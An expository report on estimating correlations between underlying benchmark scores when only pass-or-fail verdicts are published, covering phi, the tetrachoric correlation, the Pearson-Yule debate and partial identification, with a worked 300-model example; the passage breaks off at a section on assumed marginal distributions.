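# Estimating correlations between underlying scores from pass-or-fail benchmark results

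## What a pass-or-fail result shows and what it hides

A benchmark for an AI model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, usually with a number such as the share of tasks the model got right. An evaluator who uses the score to make a decision, such as whether to release the model, chooses a pass mark, the threshold above which a score counts as a pass, and may then publish only whether the model passed. An outsider who wants to know how two benchmarks relate then has only a list of passes and fails for each. Psychologists studied how much one can infer from such lists about the correlation between the underlying scores long before there were AI evaluators, because exam questions and diagnoses produce the same sort of data.

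### Ability, score and verdict

We can think of a model's ability as the share of tasks it would get right, out of all those the benchmark might have contained. The evaluator runs the model on the tasks in the benchmark and gets a raw score. This score differs from the ability by some error, because the tasks are only a sample and because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. The evaluator then compares the raw score with the pass mark to decide whether the model passes.

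On a benchmark of 50 tasks with a pass mark of 68%, a model with an ability of 70% might have a slightly unlucky run, solve 33 tasks (66%) and fail. A weaker model, with an ability of 66%, might solve 35 (70%) and pass. A third model that solves all 50 tasks gets the same verdict as the one that solved 35. The verdict is therefore still affected by the error in the raw score, but it no longer shows how far the score was from the pass mark. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026), a mathematical analysis of the suites of tests that a model must pass before release, also treats most benchmark verdicts as averages over many items with a threshold applied.

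### What people want the correlation for

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together. The Pearson correlation is the two quantities' covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. The rank correlation (Spearman's) is the same calculation done on ranks, so it doesn't change under any rescaling that keeps the order. Three models that score 1, 2 and 3 on one test and 1, 2 and 10 on another have a rank correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.91.

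One reason to compute the correlation between two tests is to learn whether they measure the same thing. *BenchScope* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.96 between BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam, among the models on a public leaderboard. Running the second test therefore adds little to a ranking of those models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models consistently. Among safety benchmarks labelled with refusal, bias or safety detection, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. But even a high correlation may not mean that two benchmarks measure the same concept. In the same data, whether two benchmarks both used a language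 model as the judge was a better predictor of their correlation than whether they shared a concept.

People also want to know whether safety rises with capability. If it does, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, and *Safetywashing* (2024) concluded that around half of AI safety benchmarks are open to this. *PropensityBench* (2025), by contrast, reported a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a widely used rating of general language capability. The choice of score can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring the same answers from 20 models on R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The rank correlation with the knowledge exam MMLU was +0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of the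 success rates on unsafe and harmless records) and +0.16 for the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless.

The last and most practical reason is that the correlation affects how much protection a second test adds. Similar benchmarks tend to miss the same flaws, so passing a second one is weaker evidence than it looks. Pollanen calculates the effect for a pool with 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one, where each test wrongly passes 30% of the unacceptable models and wrongly fails 5% of the acceptable ones. Suppose a model must pass every test, and the evaluator wants 99% of the cleared models to be acceptable. If the tests are independent, 8 are enough. If the scores behind the verdicts correlate at 0.3, it takes 74 tests, and at 0.5 it takes 5,182. These figures come from a mathematical model with assumed error rates, and no one has measured them in a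 real release process. The correlation here is the one among unacceptable models alone and among acceptable models alone, which can be quite different from the correlation in a mixed pool.

All the empirical studies above had scores to work with. The trouble starts when there are only verdicts.

### Three hundred models and two tests

This report applies every method to the same small, invented example. An evaluator gives two tests to 300 models and publishes which models passed each test.

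| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Failed first test | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

A two-by-two table gives the number of models that pass both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The pass rate, the share of models that pass, is one half on each test. If the verdicts were unrelated, about a quarter of the 300 models, or 75, would pass both. Since 100 do, the verdicts are positively related.

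The standard measure of how strongly is the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation between two pass-or-fail variables coded 1 and 0. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two pass rates and $p_{11}$ for the share that pass both. Then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

and for the table above this is (1/3 − 1/4) divided by 1/4, or 1/3.

The phi of 1/3 describes the verdicts correctly, but it should not be taken as the correlation between the scores. Savalei, Bonett and Bentler (2015), in *CFA with binary variables in small samples*, a methods paper from psychology, warn that when continuous attributes lie behind binary indicators, Pearson correlations among the indicators will misstate the correlations among the attributes. The gap can be large. As an extreme case, suppose the pass mark on both tests is 50 points. The 100 models that pass both tests all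 score 90 on each, the 100 that fail both all score 10 on each, and every model that passes only one scores 51 on that test and 49 on the other. The table is unchanged and phi is still 1/3, but the Pearson correlation between the scores is 0.999. Real scores are not expected to look like this, but the verdicts alone cannot rule it out.

Each of the 300 models can be plotted as a dot, with its first score on the horizontal axis and its second on the vertical. If all the dots dropped straight down onto the horizontal axis, they would form a pile that is tallest where the most models have similar scores. The shape of that pile is the marginal distribution of the first score, which is its distribution taken alone. Pushing the dots against the vertical axis instead gives the marginal distribution of the second score. If every score is replaced by its rank, both marginal distributions become flat,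 because there is one model at each rank. Any pattern left in the plot is then due to how the two scores depend on each other. Statisticians call that pattern the copula. A rank correlation depends only on the copula, while a Pearson correlation also depends on the marginal distributions.

The two pass marks are a vertical line and a horizontal line that cut the sheet into four regions. The two-by-two table gives the number of dots in each region. In the running example, both lines go through the middle rank, with 150 models on either side of each line. The evaluator has not published where the dots sit within each region.

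### Scores that exist and scores that nobody computed

The latent score is the continuous score behind a pass-or-fail verdict. The latent correlation is the Pearson correlation between two latent scores in a stated population. "Latent" covers two different situations.

Sometimes a pass-or-fail result hides a score that the evaluator computed but did not release. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* catalogues 84 benchmarks and notes that many circulate in several versions that score the same items differently. MLE-bench, in which models enter machine-learning competitions, comes as raw competition scores, a continuous score, a binary score, and a record of whether the model did better than the median. Someone with only the last version would be missing scores that exist and have a definite distribution, which whoever holds them could easily check.

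In the other situation, there was never a measured score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations between single questions to find faulty ones. Each answer is right or wrong, and the method assumes that this depends on whether a continuous variable behind the question passes a threshold. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) treats yes-or-no statements of confidence from pairs of models in the same way. In both papers the latent score is a theoretical assumption, and one can reasonably doubt that it exists. Savalei and colleagues contrast HIV test results, where people usually think of the underlying condition as present or absent, with most educational data, where people believe there is a continuous trait with a threshold on it.

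Whether a bell-shaped distribution is a safe assumption depends on whether the underlying score was ever computed. A score that nobody computed has no scale of its own, so one can stretch it in any way that preserves the order without changing any pass-or-fail result. Giving each such score, taken alone, a bell-shaped distribution is therefore largely a convention, though how two of them vary together is still a real assumption. A percentage score that was computed but withheld already has a scale. Its values may have bunched up near 100%, so assuming a bell shape for it could be wrong.

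### Error in the scores themselves

If the evaluator published every raw score, we could calculate the correlation between the scores. That correlation would still not be the correlation between the abilities, because the scores measure the abilities with error.

Charles Spearman, the English psychologist behind the rank correlation, took up the problem of such accidental errors in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). His complaint, as he put it in a paper of 1910, was that an estimated correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone happened to measure the two things. The remedy needs one more quantity, the reliability of a test: the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between the models, with the rest coming from error. If the errors on the two tests are independent of the abilities and of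 each other, they cancel out of the covariance on average, so the covariance of the scores equals the covariance of the abilities. The variances do not escape so easily. Each is the variance of the ability plus the variance of the error. Dividing the same covariance by larger standard deviations gives a smaller correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{scores}} = \rho_{\text{abilities}} \times \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

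where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two reliabilities. This is the attenuation formula, as *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives it.

Suppose the abilities in a pool of models average 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each task result is an independent draw. With 50 tasks, the error variance is about 40 squared points and the variance of the abilities is 100, so the reliability is 100/140, or 0.71. With 500 tasks, it is 0.96. If the abilities on two such tests correlate at 0.8, the scores correlate at 0.57 when each test has 50 tasks and at 0.77 when each has 500. Adding more models to the pool does not reduce this shortfall, as the old textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* already noted.

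Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. This estimate is often unstable, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates and a small error in a low reliability can change the result a lot. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, estimates of a true correlation of 0.80 ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied the correction to two measures computed on images, separately within each of 100 classes, and got a value outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 of them.

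If each model has only one pass-or-fail result on each test, no method can estimate the tests' reliabilities. The two-by-two table of results can therefore yield at most the latent correlation, which is the correlation between underlying scores that still include measurement error. This may be the right target for a release decision, since the release rule uses those same scores. But it underestimates, by an unknown factor, the correlation needed to judge whether two tests measure the same thing.

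### Three positions

People who have only a two-by-two table have three options. They can assume that the latent scores are jointly normal and solve for the one correlation that reproduces the table, called the tetrachoric correlation, which is 0.5 for the running example. They can avoid assuming a shape and report every correlation the table allows, which is called partial identification. Or, if they only need to know whether a release rule works, they can skip the correlation and test the rule on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable, an option that Pollanen also works out. People who prefer different options disagree about four things: which population of models the correlation is supposed to describe, whether anyone can check the assumption of normality, how much the answer depends on where the evaluator set the pass mark, and what the withheld scores would add if released.

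## Estimating the correlation by assuming normal scores

Karl Pearson introduced the tetrachoric correlation in 1900, in a paper on traits that nobody could measure on a scale. He later explained in *On the Theory of Contingency* (1904) that he had ordered eye colours by how much orange pigment they seemed to contain, then used the 1900 method to work out the underlying scale. His mentor Francis Galton refereed the 1900 paper and recommended publication, but could not comment on the mathematics (*Referee's report by Francis Galton*, 1899).

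Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, reprints one of Pearson's examples, a table of 2,081 smallpox patients. Of the 1,604 vaccinated patients, 42 died, and of the 477 unvaccinated patients, 94 died. The phi coefficient between vaccination and recovery is 0.3. Pearson treated recovery or death as a crude measure of a continuous quantity, the severity of the attack, and vaccination as a crude measure of another, immunity. He assumed that the two quantities had a joint normal distribution and looked for the correlation, here 0.6, that would produce the observed share of patients in each of the table's four cells.

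The assumption of an underlying score fits benchmark results better than it fits deaths from smallpox. Pearson's former student Udny Yule objected that death is not a low value on any scale, but a benchmark result usually does come from comparing a score with a pass mark.

Ekström gives several possible reasons for choosing a normal distribution. Statisticians of the time expected most natural traits to follow one, and nobody had worked out another two-variable distribution well enough to use. The choice is also convenient. Once each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is the only unknown in a joint normal distribution. If the two pass rates are fixed, the share that passes both tests determines the rest of the two-by-two table, which gives one equation for that unknown.

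### From two pass rates to one correlation

We call the two latent scores $x$ and $y$ and rescale each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which doesn't change their correlation. The calculation has three steps.

The evaluator's pass mark becomes a normal threshold, which is its distance from the average score in standard deviations. If a share $p_1$ of the models passes the first test, the threshold $h$ must leave exactly that share of a bell curve to its right. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point,

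$$h = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_1), \qquad k = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_2).$$

A pass rate of 50% gives a threshold of 0, 20% gives 0.84, and 80% gives −0.84.

Next, write the share of models that should pass both tests as the volume under the joint normal density above both thresholds:

$$p_{11} = \int_h^\infty \!\! \int_k^\infty \varphi(x,y;\rho)\,dy\,dx, \qquad \varphi(x,y;\rho) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

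Finally, put in the observed value of $p_{11}$ and solve for $\rho$. The solution is the tetrachoric correlation.

There might in principle be several solutions, or none. De Leeuw (2009), in *Tetrachoric Correlations and the Pearson Package*, rules this out with a short argument. Differentiating the normal density with respect to $\rho$ gives the same result as differentiating it once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $y$. Integrating over the region where models pass both tests undoes the last two differentiations, and all that remains is the height of the density at the corner of that region:

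$$\frac{\partial p_{11}}{\partial \rho} = \varphi(h,k;\rho).$$

The density is positive everywhere, so the joint pass rate rises strictly with the correlation. It starts, at $\rho = -1$, from the smallest joint pass rate that is compatible with the two separate pass rates, and at $\rho = 1$ it reaches the largest. Every value in between corresponds to exactly one correlation. (De Leeuw credits Pearson with this result, but Ekström, who also proved it, had not found the theorem in the literature.)

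In the running example, half of the models pass each test, so both thresholds are 0. The density at the corner is then $1/(2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2})$. At $\rho = 0$ the verdicts are independent and the joint pass rate is 1/4. Adding up the increases from there gives

$$p_{11} = \frac14 + \int_0^\rho \frac{dr}{2\pi\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac14 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

The observed joint pass rate is 100/300, or 1/3. So $\arcsin\rho$ has to be $\pi/6$, and $\rho$ is 0.5.

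At other pass marks there is usually no such formula, so a computer has to find the solution by successive approximation. Newton's method works well because the slope it needs is the density. Starting from $\rho = 0$, it gives 0.524 for the running example after one step, 0.5002 after two and 0.5000 after three. Pearson had to use a long series instead, which converges slowly when the correlation is close to 1. Yule noted in his textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, that the method had been widely used, but warned that only advanced students would be able to follow Pearson's paper.

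Statisticians have proposed at least ten shortcuts since. Savalei and colleagues use one that needs only the two pass rates and the odds ratio $\omega$, which is the number of models in the two cells where the verdicts agree, multiplied together, divided by the same product for the two cells where they differ:

$$\rho \approx \cos\frac{\pi}{1+\omega^{c}}, \qquad c = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac{|p_1-p_2|}{5} - (\tfrac12 - p_{\min})^2\right),$$

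where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest of the two pass rates and two fail rates. In the running example $\omega$ is 4 and $c$ is 1/2, so the shortcut gives cos(π/3), which is exactly 0.5. It does worse when the correlation is high and the thresholds lie on opposite sides of the average. With thresholds of −0.8 and 0.3 and a true correlation of about 0.9, its answer is too low by 0.08.

### How precise the estimate is

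Another sample of 300 models from the same population would give a slightly different table and so a different estimate. To find out how different, De Leeuw uses the delta method: work out how fast the estimate changes with the share of models in each cell, then combine those slopes with the sampling variation in the shares. His formula covers any pair of thresholds. At median pass marks it becomes very simple, because small changes in the number of models that pass both tests, or neither, have no direct effect on the estimate. To a first approximation, all that matters is $d$, the share of models that pass one test and fail the other:

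$$\rho = \cos(\pi d).$$

In the running example, $d$ is 1/3. Its standard deviation from sample to sample is $\sqrt{d(1-d)/n}$, or 0.027 for 300 models. Ignoring the sign, the slope of the cosine curve at that point is $\pi\sin(\pi d)$, or 2.72. Multiplying the two gives a standard error of 0.074 for the estimated correlation.

A sample with unusually many strong models has a larger share passing both tests, but it also has higher pass rates on each test, so the estimated thresholds shift too and cancel much of the effect. Treating the thresholds as known, and letting only the share passing both tests vary, would give 0.148, twice the correct value.

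With a standard error of 0.074, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.65. If the evaluator had published the scores, and they were jointly normal, the standard error of the Pearson correlation would be $(1-\rho^2)/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.043. The squared ratio of the two errors implies that 300 pairs of verdicts give about as much information about the correlation as 103 pairs of scores.

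Both standard errors assume that the 300 models are independent draws from the population of interest, which is doubtful if many of them come from the same few developers. They also don't account for the possibility that the scores aren't normal. Adding more models would shrink the standard errors but would not remove the error caused by assuming the wrong distribution.

### Tests with more than two grades

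Some evaluators publish grades such as low, medium and high instead of pass or fail. The same model then has more thresholds, and statisticians call the resulting correlation polychoric. Olsson (1979) compared two ways of estimating it. Joint maximum likelihood chooses the thresholds and the correlation together to make the observed table as probable as possible. The two-step method calculates the thresholds from the totals for each test, as above, and then chooses only the correlation by maximum likelihood.

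For two pass-or-fail tests, the two methods give the same answer as long as no cell is empty. The model has three unknowns (two thresholds and a correlation) and the table has three free shares, so both methods can reproduce the table perfectly. A good fit to a two-by-two table is therefore no evidence that the underlying scores are normal. With three grades on each test, the model has five unknowns and the table has eight free shares, so the fit is usually imperfect and the two estimates can differ a little.

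Welz, Mair and Alfons (2024) explain in *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* that, if the latent scores are jointly normal, the joint estimate converges on the true correlation as the sample grows and makes full use of the information in the grades. The two-step method is faster to compute but not quite optimal in theory. Most users can pick either, and Fox documents both in *polychor*, the manual page for a function in the statistical language R.

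### Empty cells

A table with an empty cell causes more trouble. If no model passes the harder test while failing the easier one, the tetrachoric correlation is exactly 1. If no model passes both tests, or none fails both, it is −1. De Leeuw lists all the cases, including the one where every model passes one of the tests. A row or column of the table is then empty, so every correlation from −1 to 1 fits equally well. Ekström sets the coefficient to zero in that case, presuming independence until there is evidence against it. For a benchmark that every model passes, it seems better to report that the correlation can't be estimated.

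An estimate of 1 or −1 can easily arise by chance. Suppose the latent correlation is 0.5, and 20% of models pass a hard test while 80% pass an easy one. In a sample of 300 models, an average of 2.5 would pass the hard test and fail the easy one. In about 8% of such samples, no model would do so, and the estimate would be 1.

Ekström warns that the same problem arises with rare, unrelated events. If 100 models take two independent tests, each with a 5% pass rate, no model passes both in about three samples out of four. The estimate is then −1, although the true correlation is zero. The phi coefficient for such a table is close to zero, so it is much more accurate here.

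The usual remedy for an empty cell is to add a fraction of a case. Savalei and colleagues add 0.5 to every cell, which removes most of the bias in the logarithm of the odds ratio. De Leeuw mentions the alternative of adding 0.5 only to the empty cell and adjusting the other cells to keep the pass rates the same. If 5 of 100 models pass each test and none passes both, the first method changes the estimate from −1 to about 0.09, and the second changes it to about 0.19. Such large changes from adding half a model to a cell show that the table contains very little information about the correlation.

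### Several tests at once

Researchers often want the correlation for every pair among more than two tests. Eight tests make 28 pairs, and the standard methods estimate each pair's tetrachoric correlation from its own two-by-two table. The 28 estimates then go into a matrix with ones on the diagonal. Even when each estimate is good on its own, it may be impossible for any set of scores to have all 28 correlations at once.

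Three sets of scores cannot have correlations of 0.9 between the first and second, 0.9 between the first and third, and only 0.5 between the second and third. Estimates can still come out this way if different models took different tests, because each table then describes a different group. If each score has variance 1, these correlations would give the second score plus the third minus 1.8 times the first a variance of −0.24, and a variance cannot be negative. A correlation matrix is possible only if every weighted sum of the scores has a variance of at least zero, or equivalently if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

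The correlation matrix can also be invalid when every model has taken every test. If one table has an empty cell, its estimated correlation may be exactly 1. Two scores with a correlation of 1 are the same score apart from their units, so they must have equal correlations with any third test. But those two correlations are estimated from separate tables, and the estimates will almost never be equal. If they are 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the matrix is invalid.

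Many methods of factor analysis need a valid matrix, so people repair an invalid one first. One repair sets the negative eigenvalues to zero, rebuilds the matrix and rescales it so that the diagonal is 1 again. In the example above, this changes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.87, 0.87 and 0.50. Another shrinks all the correlations towards zero by the same proportion until the matrix is just valid, which gives 0.86, 0.86 and 0.48. People can also use the valid matrix closest to the original, or avoid the problem by fitting a single joint normal model to all the tests.

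Repaired correlations no longer reproduce the tables they were estimated from, but this hardly matters if the changes are small compared with the standard errors. A large repair suggests that the tables describe different populations, the sample is too small, or the scores are not jointly normal.

Small samples are a problem even when the matrix is valid. Savalei and colleagues cite simulations in which the methods needed at least 100, 250 or 1,000 cases, depending on the model and the version of the method. They ran their own simulations with eight pass-or-fail variables and samples of 20, 50 and 100. Confidence intervals and tests for individual parameters performed best with the odds-ratio shortcut and a simple fitting method that gives every correlation equal weight. The theoretically optimal weights are numerous and have to be estimated, so in a small sample they can add more noise than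 they remove.

### The link to factor analysis and item response theory

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between tests by a few common causes, called factors. In the simplest case there is one factor $\theta$, such as general ability, and each latent score is a mixture of it and something specific to the test:

$$y_j = \lambda_j\theta + e_j.$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is the correlation between test $j$ and the factor. If the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two latent scores on the same factor is the product of their loadings. In the simulations by Savalei and colleagues, for instance, tests with loadings of 0.6 on the same factor had a latent correlation of 0.36. Tests with the same loadings on two factors with a correlation of 0.5 had a latent correlation of 0.18.

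Item response theory begins from the other end. It models the probability that someone with a given ability will pass an item, which may be a single question or a whole test. In the normal-ogive version, this probability follows a cumulative bell curve:

$$P(\text{pass}\mid\theta) = \Phi\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

The difficulty $b$ is the ability at which half of the models pass, and the discrimination $a$ measures how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

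The two models are the same thing in different notation. Suppose the latent score $y_j$ and the factor both have a standard deviation of 1, and the specific part is normal. The specific part then has a variance of $1-\lambda^2$. A model with ability $\theta$ passes if its latent score exceeds the threshold $h$, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\theta - h}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}\right).$$

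Comparing this with the normal-ogive formula gives $a = \lambda/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ and $b = h/\lambda$. Solving the first of these for the loading gives

$$\lambda = \frac{a}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}.$$

In the running example, the product of the two loadings must be 0.5. If the tests are equally good measures of the factor, each has a loading of 0.71 and a discrimination of 1. But loadings of 0.9 and 0.56 would fit just as well. We need a third test to distinguish between these pairs of loadings, since the square of the first loading is then $\rho_{12}\rho_{13}/\rho_{23}$.

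A researcher who fits a normal-ogive model and also assumes that ability is normal across the population has assumed jointly normal latent scores. Most current work uses a logistic curve instead, which makes little difference. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, include the conventional scaling constant of 1.702, which keeps the logistic curve within 0.01 of the normal one. They estimate a separate ability for each language model, so they don't need abilities to be normal across the pool, but they still need the assumed curve to be right. The assumption behind a tetrachoric correlation is therefore closely related to one that researchers routinely make when they model answers to single questions.

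### The case for the coefficient

Unlike phi, the tetrachoric correlation is meant to estimate the correlation between the underlying scores. Its assumption that scores are normally distributed is also a reasonable first guess for many benchmarks. By the central limit theorem, a score that averages many separate tasks will have roughly normal measurement error, although the models' abilities themselves could have any distribution. And if nobody ever computed the underlying scores, giving each benchmark's scores a normal distribution is largely a choice of scale.

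Pearson and his colleague David Heron defended the method in 1913 in an almost 200-page reply to Yule. They thought it absurd to treat categories as numbers, and asked, "Does Mr Yule look upon death as the addition of one unit to recovery?" (quoted in Ekström).

They also complained that phi often cannot reach 1, and this criticism has held up well. In *Measuring Dependence between Events*, Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) argue that a measure of dependence between two yes-or-no variables should lie between −1 and 1, and be zero exactly when the two are independent. It should reach 1 when they are as positively related as their separate rates permit, and −1 when they are as negatively related as those rates permit. For fixed rates, it should rise with the share of cases in which both events happen. Exchanging the two variables should not change it, and swapping "yes" and "no" on one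 of them should only reverse its sign. The tetrachoric correlation meets all of these conditions, whereas phi can reach ±1 only in special cases.

Their example is another smallpox table, from Leicester, where 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. Phi is 0.23, which looks weak, but with the same numbers of vaccinations and deaths it would have been only 0.28 even if every vaccinated patient had survived. The tetrachoric correlation is 0.61.

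Pohle and colleagues show that several coefficients besides the tetrachoric correlation have these properties, without assuming normal scores. They find the tetrachoric construction somewhat artificial unless a normal distribution really underlies the data. In the running example, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5, Cole's coefficient is 0.33 and Yule's Q is 0.6. All three are sensible measures of how strongly the verdicts go together, but only the normal model gives a reason to read 0.5 as the correlation between the scores.

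Ekström thinks the old quarrel was overblown. For any fixed pair of pass rates, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation, and the two always have the same sign. He concludes that the choice between them is mostly a matter of preference. That seems right if you only want to know whether two tests are positively related, but it is much less convincing if you use the correlation in a further calculation. In Pollanen's model of release testing, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 adds thousands of tests, so confusing the running example's phi of 0.33 with its tetrachoric correlation of 0.5 could change the number of tests by thousands.

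The best argument for the tetrachoric correlation is that, if the latent scores are jointly normal, moving the pass mark changes the table of pass-or-fail results but not the correlation. The following figures are for a population with a latent correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the standard error of the tetrachoric correlation in a sample of 300 models.

| Pass rates on the two tests | Share passing both | Phi | Tetrachoric correlation | Standard error |
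|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.074 |
| 20% and 20% | 8.7% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| 20% and 80% | 19.2% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.114 |

The evaluator changed only the pass marks across these three cases, but an outsider comparing phi might conclude that the tests had become less closely related. The tetrachoric correlation stays the same, though its estimate gets less precise as the pass marks move away from the middle.

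This also lets the evaluator predict results at untried pass marks. Suppose the evaluator in the running example makes the first test harder, so that 60 of the 300 models pass it, and the second easier, so that 240 do. With a latent correlation of 0.5, about 57 models should pass both. Assuming instead that phi stays at 1/3 gives 64, which is impossible because only 60 models pass the first test.

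## Reporting only the range of correlations the data allow

Yule (1912) attacked the tetrachoric correlation in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, provoking a long reply from Pearson and Heron. He objected to inventing scales for outcomes such as death, since people who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead", and took phi to be the correlation in such cases. Nobody could verify that the supposed scores were normal either, because the four counts in a table could be the same whether they were or not. Yule wrote that the method gave at best "a hypothetical correlation between supposititious variables".

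Yule had another argument, which applies even when a real score lies behind each verdict. Pearson had stated his assumption about each characteristic separately: each reflects some normally distributed variable. Yule replied that this is not enough. One can stretch the scale of a single score until its distribution is bell-shaped, but two bell-shaped scores need not be jointly normal.

A simple counterexample fits the running example. Suppose the first scores have a normal distribution with mean 0, and each model's second score equals its first with probability 2/3 and is the negative of its first with probability 1/3. The second scores then have the same normal distribution as the first. With both pass marks at 0, a third of the models pass both tests, a sixth pass only the first, a sixth pass only the second, and a third pass neither, as in the table. But the dots on the plot form an X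 instead of a cloud, and the correlation is 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3, while the tetrachoric correlation is 0.5.

Yule concluded that the coefficient gives the right answer only if the joint distribution is normal or becomes normal when one stretches the two axes separately. He called such distributions "strained normal". They are now called distributions with a normal copula.

If a distribution is strained normal, the coefficient should be the same wherever the dividing lines fall. Yule took tables with many grades, cut them into two-by-two tables at different places, and recalculated the coefficient. For Pearson's own data on the eye colours of fathers and sons, 16 different cuts gave coefficients from 0.27 to 0.58, and Pearson had published 0.55. In the 1901 census, the ages of husbands and wives in 5.3 million married couples in England and Wales had a correlation of 0.91. The coefficient was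 0.78 when Yule divided husbands and wives at age 20, 0.97 at age 50, and 0.80 at age 85.

Pearson had noticed the problem himself in 1900, in a passage that Yule later quoted. The coefficients for the heights of fathers and sons varied with where the dividing line was drawn, by more than chance seemed to explain, and Pearson blamed the assumption of normality. He added that it would be hard to find a better candidate for a normal distribution than height. Yule thought this should have warned Pearson, and complained that within weeks he was again treating the coefficient as a true correlation.

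In their 1913 reply, which Ekström quotes, Pearson and Heron accused Yule of inventing methods that had no reasoned theory behind them but possessed "the dangerous fascination of easy application". They also wrote that his coefficient Q had no adequate physical interpretation. This criticism has merit, since Q doesn't estimate the correlation between the scores. But a weakness in Q isn't evidence that the scores are normally distributed, and the X-shaped example fits the table just as well as the normal one does.

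### Any correlation fits the table

Grønneberg, Moss and Foldnes (2020), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Binary Data*, studied what one can still conclude about a latent correlation if one accepts Yule's objection. They looked for every latent correlation compatible with a given two-by-two table. If no cell is empty and one knows nothing about the distribution of the scores, any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 is compatible with the table.

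The proof needs only four different pairs of scores. In the running example, set both pass marks at 0, choose two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, and give the models these scores:

| Verdicts | Models | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 100 | $a$ | $a$ |
| Pass only the first | 50 | $b$ | $-b$ |
| Pass only the second | 50 | $-b$ | $b$ |
| Fail both | 100 | $-a$ | $-a$ |

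The mean score on each test is 0. The average product of the two scores is $(2a^2-b^2)/3$, and each test has a variance of $(2a^2+b^2)/3$. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{2a^2-b^2}{2a^2+b^2}.$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, this is 17/19, or 0.89. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, it is −7/11, or −0.64. To get any other correlation, choose

$$\frac{b}{a} = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}.$$

For a correlation of 0, $b$ must be 1.41 times $a$, and for a correlation of 0.99 it must be a tenth of $a$. The models in the opening section that scored 90, 51, 49 or 10, with a pass mark of 50, follow this construction, with $a = 40$ and $b = 1$.

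Grønneberg and colleagues work through the algebra for other tables in an online appendix. The mean scores are no longer always zero, but the covariance still has the form $a^2c_1 - b^2c_2$. Here $c_1$ depends only on the two cells where the verdicts agree and $c_2$ only on the two where they differ, and both are positive. Making $a$ large and $b$ small moves the correlation towards 1, doing the opposite moves it towards −1, and every value in between is possible. The correlation can't reach 1 or −1, because all the dots would have to lie on one straight line, which always misses at least one of the four regions of the plot.

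The same argument works for scores that take more than four values, because replacing each of the four points with a small cloud of dots hardly changes the correlation. Requiring scores to lie between 0 and 100, as percentages do, doesn't narrow the range of possible correlations, because the correlation depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $b$. Testing more models, even a million, would give more precise estimates of the four shares in the table, but every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 would still be compatible with them.

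Grønneberg and colleagues also prove that publishing other facts about the models doesn't by itself narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator adds each model's size to the list of verdicts. Any joint distribution of scores that is consistent with the verdicts alone is also consistent with the verdicts and sizes together. The sizes can narrow the range only if the evaluator assumes something about how size relates to the scores.

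### Assuming a distribution for each score

The four-point construction works because we were free to choose the marginal distributions. An evaluator could remove that freedom by publishing a histogram of the scores on each test, without showing which model got which score. Or an outsider could assume that each score is normally distributed, without assuming that the two are jointly normal. In either case, we can calculate an interval that must contain the correlation.

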